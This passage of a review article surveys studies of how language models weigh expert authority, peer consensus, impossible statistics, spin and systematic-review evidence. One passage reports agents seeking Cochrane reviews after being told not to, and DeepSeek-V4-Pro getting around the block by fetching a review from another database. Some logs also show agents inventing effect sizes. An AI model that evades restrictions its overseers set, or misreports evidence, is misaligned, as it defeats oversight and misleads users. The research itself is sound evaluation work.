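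Mammen and colleagues also looked for the source of the effect inside the models. They recorded the models' internal activity on correct answers written in the style of a professor or a high-school student, without naming either, and calculated the average difference between the two. When a physician endorsed a wrong answer, subtracting this difference from a model's internal activity as it answered brought its accuracy back toward normal. The models therefore seem to represent expertise in a general way that covers both job titles and writing style. But with this change, a model would presumably also lose the benefit of physicians' correct advice.

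How much a model should defer depends on its own competence as well as the expert's. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the same source can improve a model's accuracy on questions where the model is weak and reduce it where the model is strong. No rule based only on the source's reliability was optimal for any of the nine models studied. Models take some account of subject matter. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), five of six models gave more credit to a speaker with a record of predicting river levels accurately when the claims were about other natural causes, but not when they were about spirits.

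### False medical claims with a doctor's endorsement

The largest of these studies tested models on medical misinformation. Mahmud Omar, Vera Sorin and colleagues published it in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, according to *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a press release from the New York health system Mount Sinai. The team gave models health myths from social media, short invented cases, and real hospital discharge notes into which doctors had inserted false recommendations. One altered note advised patients with a bleeding, inflamed esophagus to drink cold milk.

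Science-Based Medicine, a website that reviews medical claims, reports that the 20 models accepted 32% of the false claims when the prompt was neutral and 35% when it included a senior doctor's endorsement. The difference is small, and the example prompts differ in more than the endorsement. The neutral one asks the model to look for incorrect information, while the other asks whether it considers the statement correct.

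Comparing endorsers with each other gives a larger difference. According to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, a summary on a health-management site, models accepted only about one claim in eight when the prompt appealed to popular opinion. They may have learned that "everyone says this works" is a common sign of misinformation. Acceptance was also much higher for discharge notes (46%) than for social media (9%). Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) emphasized this contrast, but the claims also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of clinical language.

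A smaller study better isolates the effect of an expert's endorsement. In *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı (2026) gave 200 diagnostic cases to ChatGPT-5.3, Gemini 3, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, with extended reasoning switched off. In one version of the prompt, they wrote that the finding "is thought to be associated with" a plausible but wrong diagnosis. In another, they attributed the same diagnosis to a specialist radiologist. The odds that a model would adopt the wrong diagnosis were 2.9 times as high when it was attributed to the specialist.

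When Geduk and colleagues gave models a radiologist's wrong opinion, the models' average accuracy fell from 58.8% to 35.5%. Their stated confidence fell only from about 90% to 77%, and it was no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The researchers tested only wrong suggestions, so the study doesn't show how much correct advice would have helped.

When the user is the expert, a model's deference mixes with sycophancy. In *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), the odds that a model would give in to a user's medical error over several turns were 2.62 times as high for physicians as for laypeople, although models gave in only 4.65% of the time overall. *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) found that accuracy fell sharply when a user wrote "I am a medical expert" alongside a wrong answer. Moving the statement about expertise to the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, restored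 most of the lost accuracy. The stated expertise was the same in both places, so a model judging the person's reliability should have responded the same way.

### Conformity among AI agents

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after several others had all given the same obviously wrong answer. People went along with the group about a third of the time. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) adapted the experiment for 12 open models, using text versions of Asch's lines along with science and logic questions. When seven peers all gave the same wrong answer, the models switched to it 13.3% of the time.

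The researchers then told each model that it belonged to Group Blue. Conformity was 16.4% when the wrong peers were also in Group Blue and 4.2% when they were in Group Green. The colors carried no information about who was likely to be right, so Bayes' rule doesn't justify the difference. People show an even larger effect. When models reasoned step by step before answering, conformity without group labels fell to 6.7% and most of the effects of group membership disappeared.

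Hussain and Nielbo (2026) tested how 23 open models respond to both correct and incorrect majorities in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*. They used questions from MMLU (exam questions on a broad range of subjects), GPQA (difficult science questions) and SimpleQA (questions about obscure facts). Each model answered first alone, then again after reading that its peers had all given a different answer.

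| | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept a right answer when peers were wrong | 74.9% | 41.1% | 17.8% |
| Adopted the right answer when peers were right | 59.6% | 70.0% | 94.3% |

Models relied on their peers most where they knew least. This is sensible, because they answered only 9.4% of the SimpleQA questions correctly on their own, so a unanimous group was likely to know better. A wrong MMLU answer was slightly more persuasive when peers gave a one-line reason, and less persuasive when they expressed certainty. But models may give too much weight to how many peers agree. Four wrong peers led them to change 22.8% of their right answers on MMLU, twice as many as one peer did. If the peers' errors were as closely correlated as those of the small models described earlier, four peers would provide only about as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones.

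Prompts that told models to resist pressure mostly made them more skeptical of every challenge, including corrections. With the strongest earlier method, the share of correct MMLU answers that models kept rose by 7.9 percentage points, but the share of corrections they accepted fell by 15.3. Hussain and Nielbo's own prompt, which told models to judge the merits and change their answer only for a reason they could name, had the same problem.

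Reasoning before answering helped models tell when the group was right, but only in subjects such as mathematics and physics, where a model can work out the answer. In those subjects, the share of right answers that models kept rose by 7.2 points, and the share of corrections they accepted rose by 9.6 points. Reasoning didn't help with questions that depend on recall, because it gives a model nothing new to weigh against the group's opinion.

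### A replay of 100 human discussions

Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, compared groups of agents with groups of people on the Wason card task. Participants see four cards, such as E, K, 4 and 7, and choose the ones that could disprove the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, but many people choose E and 4. Shao took 100 recorded group discussions and replaced each person with an agent that started from that person's initial answer. All the agents ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash, in either chat or reasoning mode.

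Agents agreed far more often than people did. In the 45 groups where every person had spoken, the people ended in full agreement 51.1% of the time, the chat agents 85.2% and the reasoning agents 95.6%. On the original task, the reasoning agents agreed on the right answer in 84.0% of all 100 groups. Shao then replaced the letters and numbers with the words maple, birch, lantern and candle, keeping the logic the same. With these words, 74.0% of the reasoning groups agreed on a wrong answer and 24.7% on the right one.

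Agents can agree because they influence one another or because they think alike. When Shao hid the agents' messages from one another on the original task, full agreement among chat agents fell from 87.0% to 31.0%, so influence caused most of that agreement. Among reasoning agents, it fell only from 100.0% to 91.0%. The reasoning agents mostly reached the same answer separately, as we would expect from copies of one model. Shao did not hide the messages on the reworded task, so the wrong agreement there could have either cause. Each agent may have made the same error alone, in which case telling agents to resist pressure would not prevent it.

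### Models that resist skeptical users

A model's firmness under pressure can also be a poor guide to how it reaches its answers. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) tested whether three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, retreat from the scientific consensus on climate change, vaccines and evolution when a user doubts it. The user was neutral, concerned, mildly skeptical or strongly skeptical.

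None of the models weakened its support for the consensus on climate change when users were skeptical. Llama used about three times as many phrases asserting the consensus with strongly skeptical users as with neutral ones, Qwen used somewhat more, and Mistral's answers hardly changed. The tripling exaggerates how much Llama's position moved, because a judge that scored the answers directly found them close to fully accurate at every level of skepticism. When a judge compared pairs of Llama's answers, it rated the reply to the skeptic as more assertive 63.6% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

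Cheon then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect from a model's internal activity whether the user was neutral or strongly skeptical. The probes were right every time for Llama and Qwen but only 72% of the time for Mistral. He concludes that Mistral seemed robust because it largely failed to register the skepticism. The margins of error imply only about 50 test examples per model. Mistral also became more assertive after five turns of mounting skepticism, so it must register skepticism in some form. Still, the result shows how a model can hold its position without considering the objection.

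When users were skeptical, Llama's rebuttals of climate myths contained more assertions of the consensus, but its rebuttals of vaccine myths contained fewer. In long conversations about climate, its statements of basic facts were less firm, while its rebuttals of myths were firmer. We would expect less variation between subjects and ways of asking if Llama's answers had stayed firm because it understood the evidence.

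Even a model that was equally firm everywhere might only be deferring to the consensus. A user who says that climate change is overblown, without giving a reason, has offered almost no evidence about the climate, so a model should keep its position whether it understands climate science or merely repeats what climate scientists say. A more informative test would have the user raise specific objections, some sound and some not. If a user correctly pointed out an error in one temperature record, a model that understood the evidence would concede the error and explain why the other records still show warming. A model that had only learned to defend the consensus might reject sound and unsound objections equally.

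Models can also agree with experts without using their methods. In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) had three older models rate news sites from the text of their homepages. The models flagged 85% to 97% of the sites that NewsGuard, a company that rates news outlets, considers unreliable. NewsGuard's staff examine factors such as correction policies, which a homepage may not show. The models' explanations cited features like sensational language. The models also flagged reliable sites more often when those sites leaned right.

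### How far results from small models carry over

Cheon probed the internals of three models from 2023 and 2024, each with 7 to 8 billion weights, and a larger model may represent a user's skepticism quite differently. Some weaknesses are also more severe in small models than in larger ones. In the *Lancet Digital Health* study, models with fewer than 10 billion weights accepted over 45% of the false medical claims on average, while those with more than 30 billion mostly accepted under 25%.

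Size may matter mainly because larger models tend to be more accurate. Hussain and Nielbo tested models with 14 to 70 billion weights in total and found that more accurate models conformed less, but the number of weights in use made no difference. Current models are far more accurate and usually reason before answering, so they should resist wrong experts and majorities much better on questions they can work out. Geduk and colleagues cite one preprint in which five leading models gave in to users only 7.1% of the time, and more often to vulnerable users such as medical students than to authority figures.

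But the commercial models in the radiology study were also recent, and a specialist's wrong opinion reduced their accuracy by 23 points. They worked without extended reasoning, on cases they got right only 59% of the time. If competence is what protects a model, even the strongest models will tend to defer on questions they can't yet work out, including many on which the experts may be wrong.

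## How well models judge the quality of evidence

A model that weighs evidence should change its answer when the evidence for a claim gets better or worse, even if the claim and the person making it stay the same. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Rohan Pradhan and Steve Goley of Amazon tested this by varying the statistics one person reported in support of a claim, including some that were mathematically impossible.

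### Impossible statistics in a group chat

Pradhan and Goley wrote three workplace conversations in which four sources disagree about a number, and asked six models for their best estimate. In one conversation, an investment team wants to know what share of customers a company called Aurex keeps. A senior partner gives an impression, a bank and another company supply figures, and the team's analyst reports a calculation. The other two conversations are about the return on an advertising campaign and the share of a county's residents who have an infection.

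The analyst's message came in six forms:

- the estimate alone
- the estimate with a sensible method
- the estimate with a sensible method and valid statistics
- the estimate with a sensible method and impossible statistics
- the estimate with an unsuitable method, described in technical jargon
- the estimate with an unsuitable method and statistics to match

For Aurex, the sensible method is an analysis of 2,400 customer accounts that puts retention at 75%. The valid statistic is a 95% confidence interval (a range that allows for the luck of the sample) of 72% to 78%. The impossible one is an interval of 74.97% to 75.03%. For a share *p* measured on *n* accounts, the interval should extend in each direction by about

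1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

With *p* at 0.75 and *n* at 2,400, this comes to 1.7 percentage points. The impossible interval extends by only 0.03 points, and an interval that narrow would require about 8 million accounts.

The flaws in the other two conversations are harder to spot. The advertising experiment compares 14 regions, which can be split into two groups of seven in 3,432 ways. A test that compares the real split with all the others can't give a p-value (the chance of a result at least this strong if the campaign did nothing) below 1 ÷ 3,432, or about 0.0003, but the analyst reports 0.00003. In the infection conversation, the analyst reports a correlation of 0.97 between wastewater samples and clinical data, but both measurements are too noisy to correlate above about 0.75.

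The Source Preference Index shows how far a model follows the analyst:

(estimate − consensus) ÷ (focal value − consensus)

The focal value is the analyst's figure, and the consensus is the average of the other three. Suppose the analyst says 75% and the others say 45%, 48% and 45%, for an average of 46%. A model that estimates 65% scores (65 − 46) ÷ (75 − 46) = 0.66. It would score 0 if it ignored the analyst and 1 if it adopted the analyst's figure. A model should score higher when the statistics are valid than when they are impossible. The difference measures its discernment, since no score is correct in itself.

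Pradhan and Goley first checked whether the models could detect the flaws by showing them the analyst's message alone and asking for a statistical review. The models criticized every message, including the valid ones, so a review counted as a detection only if it identified the specific flaw. All six models caught the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. Five caught the impossible correlation 75% to 97% of the time, while GPT-5.4 caught it 20% of the time. No model caught the impossible p-value more than 23% of the time.

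In the full conversation, where the analyst disagreed with everyone else, neither the estimate alone nor the technical jargon had much influence on the models. A sensible method moved them most of the way toward the analyst, and valid statistics moved them further. Impossible statistics produced about 74% as much extra movement as valid ones, averaged over the models and conversations.

Models may have begun responding to sensible methods fairly recently. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Wan, Wallace and Klein found that models at the time judged a web page mostly by how closely it matched the question, and largely ignored whether it cited scientific references.

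The results behind the 74% average differ widely between conversations. Pradhan and Goley also calculated each source's share of the total influence on a model's estimate. In the Aurex conversation, the analyst's share with Claude Opus 4.5 was 60% with a sensible method and no statistics, 72% with valid statistics and 60% with impossible ones. The impossible interval added nothing to the analyst's influence on Opus or Sonnet 4.5, and almost nothing with GPT-5.4. In the infection conversation, however, the analyst's share with Opus was 75% with the valid correlation and 84% with the impossible one, even though Opus had identified that flaw in 96% of its reviews. A higher correlation usually means stronger evidence, so a model that doesn't check whether 0.97 is possible will give it more weight than the valid figure of 0.71.

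The infection conversation is therefore the best evidence that models fail to use an ability they have. The advertising conversation is much weaker evidence of this, because the models rarely recognized that flaw even when they were looking for it.

Ignoring an impossible interval may also be too generous to the analyst. An analyst who reports one has made a serious mistake or invented the figure, and either is a reason to doubt the rest of the analysis. In its written reasoning, Sonnet 4.5 questioned the interval in 29% of the Aurex conversations, more often than the other models did, but it still endorsed the analyst in about half of those cases. In one, it decided to give the analyst significant weight "despite the suspiciously tight CI".

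### Instructions to check the numbers

Pradhan and Goley tried three instructions. Telling models to think critically about all the sources made little difference. Telling them to check that each source's statistics were consistent made some models trust impossible statistics less, but those models also trusted valid ones less. The third instruction gave a checklist of the exact flaws, such as intervals that are too narrow. The researchers conclude that even the checklist produced blanket skepticism, because no model came to distrust impossible statistics while keeping its trust in valid ones.

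Their figures partly support this. Subtracting each model's score for impossible statistics from its score for valid ones gives its discernment:

| Model | No instruction | Told to verify statistics | Given the checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
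| OLMo 3.1 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.28 |

The instruction to verify made Sonnet about equally more skeptical of all statistics, lowering its score by 0.15 for impossible ones and 0.17 for valid ones. GPT-5.4 and OLMo showed nearly the same pattern. The checklist, however, made all six models better at telling valid statistics from impossible ones. Opus's score for impossible statistics fell from 0.67 to 0.28, but its score for valid ones also fell, from 0.68 to 0.50, so it gave good evidence less weight than before.

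The checklist result suggests that these models can apply a statistical check mid-conversation if someone tells them which one to use. But the checklist isn't a practical remedy, since a user would have to know what might be wrong before asking.

### Traces of the judgment inside the models

Pradhan and Goley trained probes on the internal activity of Qwen and OLMo to see what the models encoded about the analyst's message. They trained each probe on one conversation and tested it on another, so that it could not succeed by recognizing particular words. A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, so guessing gives 0.5. Probes for whether the method was suitable scored 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo. Probes for whether the statistics were possible scored 0.52 and 0.56, close to guessing.

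When the models read the analyst's message alone, the probes for impossible statistics did much better, averaging 0.87 and 0.88. Pradhan and Goley infer that the models detect the problem in isolation but no longer do so reliably in the group conversation. However, these averages also count a probe as successful if it consistently gets the answer backward. For example, a probe trained on the infection message ranked the impossible Aurex intervals as the valid ones every time. The models evidently detected some difference between the messages, but it may have been something like how precise the numbers looked, rather than a general difference between possible and impossible statistics.

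A second method, causal tracing, tests whether particular words affect the answer. The researchers scrambled Qwen's internal representation of the words describing the analyst's method and statistics, which changed its estimate. They then restored the original activity one layer at a time and measured how far the estimate moved back toward its original value. The results were nearly identical for valid and impossible statistics, so Qwen seems to have processed both in the same way.

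The description of the analyst's method affected the model's estimate most when no other source agreed with the analyst. When most of the other sources agreed, scrambling the description hardly changed the estimate. Some of this is reasonable, because the quality of one source's method matters less when the others support its conclusion. But it also means that someone who wants to mislead a model can move its estimate far from what every other source says, using a single message with a sensible method and invented statistics.

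Pradhan and Goley suggest that models learn this habit from published text, where statistics are almost always consistent with one another, so a reader who never checks them is rarely wrong. They did not test this explanation. They also had Qwen answer without reasoning first when they traced it, so the tracing results may not apply to models that reason at length. All the behavioral results come from chats with exactly four sources.

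### Spin in medical abstracts

Spin is a more common problem in published papers than impossible numbers, which are rare. A paper contains spin when it presents results in a way that makes a treatment look better than the data show. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) describes three main kinds. Researchers may leave out a disappointing outcome or add a favorable one, claim a benefit that the statistics don't support, or extend the result to patients they didn't study. Audits in various medical fields have found spin in 47% to 71% of the abstracts of trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis.

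*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models on 30 abstracts of cancer trials. None of the trials found a significant benefit on its main outcome, but every abstract made the treatment sound promising. Earlier researchers had rewritten each abstract without the spin and replaced the treatments' names with letters. In one trial, the cancer progressed at about the same rate with treatment A as with treatment B. The original abstract concluded that A was "at least as effective" as B, while the rewritten one concluded that A was not more effective.

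Yun and colleagues asked 22 models whether abstracts contained spin. The models were right 67% of the time on average, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97% of the time. The team also asked them to rate, from 0 to 10, how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. In the earlier study, medical experts had rated the likely benefit 0.71 points higher for abstracts with spin than for versions rewritten without spin. The difference was larger for all 22 models, including those that were good at detecting spin.

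The spin also remained when models summarized the abstracts in plain language for a fifth-grader. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the treatment 2.47 points higher after reading a summary of a spun abstract than after reading a summary of the version rewritten without spin.

Part of this difference may be justified. In the example above, the rewritten abstract also adds the death rates and another outcome on which the treatments did not differ, which gives readers more reason to doubt treatment A. But the experts read the same abstracts, so this doesn't explain why the models' ratings changed more than theirs did. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better. As with the impossible statistics, though, models that could find a flaw when asked did not always allow for it when answering another question.

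Readers can't detect some spin from the abstract alone. They have to compare the outcome researchers planned to measure with the one they reported to find out whether the researchers switched outcomes. Ajdovec and colleagues gave small open models 2,496 pairs of outcomes and asked whether the outcomes in each pair matched. A vote among three models was right for 90% of the pairs, but always answering "different" would have been right for 79%.

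### Matching the conclusions of systematic reviews

In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Christopher Polzak and colleagues built a test called MedEvidence from 100 Cochrane systematic reviews. Each of its 284 questions asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another. The model can also answer that the effect is uncertain or that there are not enough data. It receives the studies the reviewers used, in full or as abstracts, but not the review itself.

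Of the 25 models tested, DeepSeek V3 matched the reviewers most often, 62.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 matched them 60.4% of the time. Three clinicians who each answered 20 questions from the same material, taking about 10 minutes per question, averaged 71.7%. With so few questions, the gap between the clinicians and the best model could be due to chance. But experts working quickly also often disagree with the reviewers, so a score of 62% is better than it looks.

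The models used the studies. Without them, DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell to 32.4%, and GPT-4.1 mini's fell from 56.4% to 42.8%. Removing the studies would have made little difference if the models had only been remembering the published conclusions.

Cochrane's reviewers rate the certainty of each conclusion as high, moderate, low or very low, and the models matched their conclusions more often at each higher level. The models also seldom chose "uncertain effect", even when it was the right answer. Polzak and colleagues conclude that the models lack skepticism toward low-quality findings. But the two results partly overlap, because the reviewers mostly call an effect uncertain when the evidence is very poor, so a model that avoids that answer will do badly on poor evidence for that reason alone.

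One question was about a trial in schools that compared daily COVID testing with ten days of isolation for students and staff who had been exposed. The trial found no significant difference in infections with symptoms, and DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference". The reviewers judged the effect on infections overall to be uncertain, because many staff test results were missing and the confidence interval was wide enough to include a meaningful benefit or harm. No model gave the reviewers' answer. DeepSeek V3 had the full article, which included the information the reviewers relied on, but its explanation didn't mention the missing results or the wide confidence interval.

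Another question was whether the drug methylphenidate reduces fatigue in Parkinson's disease. The one relevant study reported that fatigue fell significantly among patients who took the drug but not among those who took a placebo. DeepSeek V3 concluded that the drug works. But patients on the placebo had also improved somewhat, and a drug's effect is the difference between the two groups. When the reviewers compared the groups directly, they found no significant difference, and again no model matched their conclusion.

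Telling models to consider each study's design, population and level of evidence helped the weakest ones but lowered DeepSeek V3's performance by nearly 20%. *MedMeta* (2026), which also tests whether models can draw conclusions from medical studies, reports that when the researchers supplied false evidence, every model worked it into a coherent but false conclusion.

Results for newer models are more encouraging. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared models with specialists who assessed papers on microbes and cancer, and found that GPT-5 models appraised the evidence about as well as the specialists. The specialists came from several fields that emphasize different aspects of a study, so there was no single agreed standard for the models to match. The smallest version, GPT-5 Nano, sometimes misunderstood technical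 terms and underrated papers as a result.

### Hiding the expert review

MedEvidence gives the model the right studies. Jung and colleagues at Princeton University instead make an agent find them, in what they call a clean room. They used 268 Cochrane reviews published after the models' training data ended. Their software lets the agent search the web and read papers, but blocks Cochrane pages and removes search results published after the review in question.

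The agent writes a paragraph, and another model splits it into single facts and compares them with the review. Precision measures how many of the agent's facts the review supports, with a penalty for contradictions. Recall measures how many of the facts in the review's conclusion the agent included. The overall score, called F1, is

2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An agent with a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 0.25 would score 0.33, which is about what the best agent in the main experiment achieved in the clean room:

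| | From memory | With web access | In the clean room |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 |
| o3-deep-research | not tested | 0.508 | 0.337 |

Web access helped o3-deep-research mostly because it could find the review. The three models that also answered from memory did little or no better when they searched in the clean room. Either they did not find useful studies or they could not use them to reach a better conclusion. Jung and colleagues examined 20 of the agents' logs and found errors in using the evidence in 18 of them, including cases where an agent overstated very uncertain evidence or invented an effect size. They found errors in finding or choosing sources in six.

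A newer OpenAI model, gpt-6.1-sol, scored 0.411 in the clean room. This score is hard to judge because no human experts have done the same task. The review's own conclusion scores 0.95, but another team of experts working from the same studies would choose different facts to include and would lose points for doing so. Even the two doctors who helped validate the scoring agreed on only 69% of their judgments about whether the review supported a fact.

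Jung reports in *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?* that agents tended to look for the experts' answer, searching for the Cochrane reviews even after the team had told them not to. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got around the block by recalling a review's identification number and requesting the text from a different database. Finding the best available review is the right thing to do for a patient, if the agent reports it correctly. But in the team's audit of public tools with unrestricted web access, 56% of the answers from Google's AI Overview contained at least one statement that contradicted the review, as did 51% of those from OpenEvidence, a tool made for doctors.

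Gumus ran a similar comparison with four open models and a different scoring method. The models averaged 0.84 to 0.90 when they could find the review and 0.32 to 0.57 when they couldn't. Much of the drop came from a limit of 40 messages per question, which cut off 43 of the 160 attempts before the model answered. When Gumus doubled the limit on the 24 questions where this happened, one model's average rose from 0.28 to 0.57. Clean-room scores can therefore reflect how efficiently an agent searches as well as how well it judges what it finds.

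Even with the review available, the models often worded their conclusions too strongly. Cochrane uses "may" for low-certainty evidence and "probably" for moderate-certainty evidence. The wording didn't match the certainty in 19% to 33% of answers, depending on the model, and most of these answers were too strong. In 92% of the mismatches, the model stated an acceptable certainty level elsewhere in the same answer. For instance, a model might rate the evidence as low-certainty but still write that the treatment "makes little or no difference".

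The two clean-room experiments found models erring in opposite directions when they had no review to guide them. In the logs that Jung and colleagues read, agents overstated weak evidence. Of the 17 failed clean-room answers that Gumus had another model classify, 10 gave a lower certainty rating than the reviewers did and only 2 claimed too much. Both samples are small and they involve different models, so they don't show whether models are generally too credulous or too cautious when they judge studies on their own.

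### Counting papers and weighing them

An AI system can count studies instead of judging their quality. Consensus, a search tool for academic papers, answers some questions with a colored bar showing how many papers say "yes", "possibly", "mixed" or "no". *AI Comes for Academics. Can We Rely on It?*, an article from the McGill Office for Science and Society, tested the tool around September 2025 by asking whether ivermectin, a drug for parasitic infections, can treat cancer. The bar suggested that most of the evidence was in favor, while the written answer said there was not enough evidence in humans. The article infers that the bar ignores the studies' quality.

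Suppose the tool finds seven laboratory studies in which a drug killed cancer cells and one large trial in which it did not help patients. Many substances that kill cells in a dish fail in people, so each laboratory study might have a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. If the seven studies are independent, their combined ratio is 1.1⁷, or about 1.9. If the trial had a 20% chance of finding no benefit when a drug works and a 95% chance when it doesn't, its ratio is 20 ÷ 95, or about 0.21. Multiplying the two ratios gives about 0.4, so the evidence as a whole makes it less likely that the drug works, even though seven of the eight studies had positive results.

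Counting significant results can also hide a real effect. One MedEvidence question was whether more people survive cardiac arrest when an untrained bystander gives continuous chest compressions than when the bystander pauses to give rescue breaths. None of the three trials found a significant difference, and a model that noted this answered "no difference". When the reviewers combined the trials, survival was 1.21 times as high with continuous compressions (confidence interval 1.01 to 1.46). If the trials had been equally large and had all found this ratio, each would have had an interval from about 0.88 to 1.66, which includes 1 (no effect). Three trials that are inconclusive individually can therefore be reasonably good evidence together if they all find an effect in the same direction.

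DeepSeek V3 had particular trouble with questions like this. It matched the reviewers 92% of the time when every study, taken alone, supported their answer, but only 41% of the time when none did. These figures are approximate because the researchers used DeepSeek V3 itself to decide what each study supported, and clinicians agreed with those decisions about three-quarters of the time.

An agent might weigh studies better if it kept an organized record of them. Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, built an agent called ProClaim to test this. As it reads, ProClaim saves facts from each paper in a file and notes whether each one supports or contradicts the claim it is checking. It uses the file to decide what to search for next, and a separate program judges when it has enough evidence to stop. The researchers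 tested it on 718 claims, such as that a certain object is a planet, from expert databases in molecular biology, astronomy and nuclear physics.

The record seems to help, since ProClaim agreed with the databases on about 72% of the claims, compared with about 64% for an agent that used the same model and search tools but kept everything in its prompt. The general-purpose agents Claude Code and Codex each agreed on about 68%. But most of ProClaim's lead over those two comes from the 85 nuclear physics claims, where it scored 52% and they scored about 20%, largely because they declined to answer. On the remaining claims, ProClaim scored about 75% and the other two about 74%. An agent that always answered "supported" would have scored 91% on the nuclear physics claims, because the databases support 77 of the 85.

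Reading more papers did not help by itself. On 406 of the biology claims, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the databases 60.3% of the time when it read one abstract that an expert had cited, and 52.2% of the time when it read five abstracts from a search. It often rejected a claim because the abstracts contained no support for it, which is a mistake if the support is in papers it hasn't read.

ProClaim's success also shows more skill at finding out what specialists have concluded than at weighing evidence. The databases record the experts' current position, which in some of them is based partly on a count of papers. In one of the biology databases, Ai and colleagues labelled a claim as supported if at least five papers agreed on the direction of the effect. An agent could match that label by counting papers, without judging the quality of any of them.

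## Whether models revise conclusions when the evidence changes

Someone who has weighed all the evidence so far should expect the next piece, on average, to leave their belief where it is. Take the earlier example of a drug with a 20% chance of working, and a large trial that would show a benefit 80% of the time if the drug works and 5% of the time if it doesn't. Overall, the trial has a 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 20% chance of showing a benefit. If it does, Bayes' rule raises the chance that the drug works to 80%. If it doesn't, the chance falls to 5%. A fall is four times as likely as a rise but only a quarter as large, so the two cancel out:

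0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 5% = 20%

This is the martingale property, under which a rational reasoner's present belief equals the average belief they expect to hold next. Someone who expected the trial to bring them to 30% on average would already have reason to believe 30%.

Confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence that fits what one already believes, breaks this rule. Suppose a skeptic starts at 20% and moves only to 40% when the trial shows a benefit. Her average belief after the trial is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 5% = 12%. An enthusiast who starts at 80% should move to about 98% after a good result and 46% after a bad one. If he refuses to go below 70%, his average is 88.5%. Anyone who knows their starting beliefs can predict before the trial that, on average, the skeptic's belief will fall and the enthusiast's will rise.

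### A measure of confirmation bias

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a measurement. They compare a model's belief before and after a step of reasoning, over many questions, and fit a straight line:

change in belief = *M* × prior belief + constant

The slope *M*, called the Martingale Score, should be 0 for an ideal reasoner and is positive for one that drifts toward what it already believed. The skeptic's belief falls by 8 points and the enthusiast's rises by 8.5, a difference of 16.5 points. They started 60 points apart, so the score for the pair is 16.5 ÷ 60 = 0.275.

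He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, on contested opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and on whether a machine-learning conference would accept a paper. GPT-4o read the models' reasoning and rated the belief expressed at each step from 0 to 1. When models reasoned alone, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt. It averaged 0.103 on contested opinions, 0.086 on papers and 0.037 on forecasts. A score of 0.037 means that a model starting at 90% moves about 3 points further up in one step than one starting at 10%, and the effect can build up over many steps.

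Prompts asking for critical thinking barely lowered the overall average, from 0.075 to 0.072. Debate between two copies of a model may work better, at least for forecasts, where none of the 18 debate scores differed significantly from 0.

A positive score can occur without bias. The martingale property concerns averages under the reasoner's own probabilities, while the score uses averages over real questions. The two match only if the reasoner starts out well calibrated. A model that first assigns 60% to claims that are true 80% of the time should become more confident as it reasons, which would give it a positive score, but its forecasts should also improve. On forecasting questions, He and colleagues found the opposite: combinations with scores further from 0 had worse Brier scores. With a score of 0.04, step-by-step forecasts were worse than answering 50% every time. The researchers did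 not establish the same link for paper reviews, perhaps because acceptance decisions are noisy.

Models also depart from Bayes' rule in other ways. *Everything Is Prediction* points out that their predictions depend on the order of the examples in a prompt, although two trials should lead to the same belief in either order.

### Agents that ignore their own experiments

He and colleagues mainly studied how beliefs change while a model thinks, but an agent that runs experiments also receives new results as it works. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran such agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight areas, mostly in chemistry and materials science. Some tasks mainly require following a procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation. Others require forming and testing hypotheses. In one of these, the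 agent must identify the ions in a solution from a limited sample. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120b, each with two kinds of scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools).

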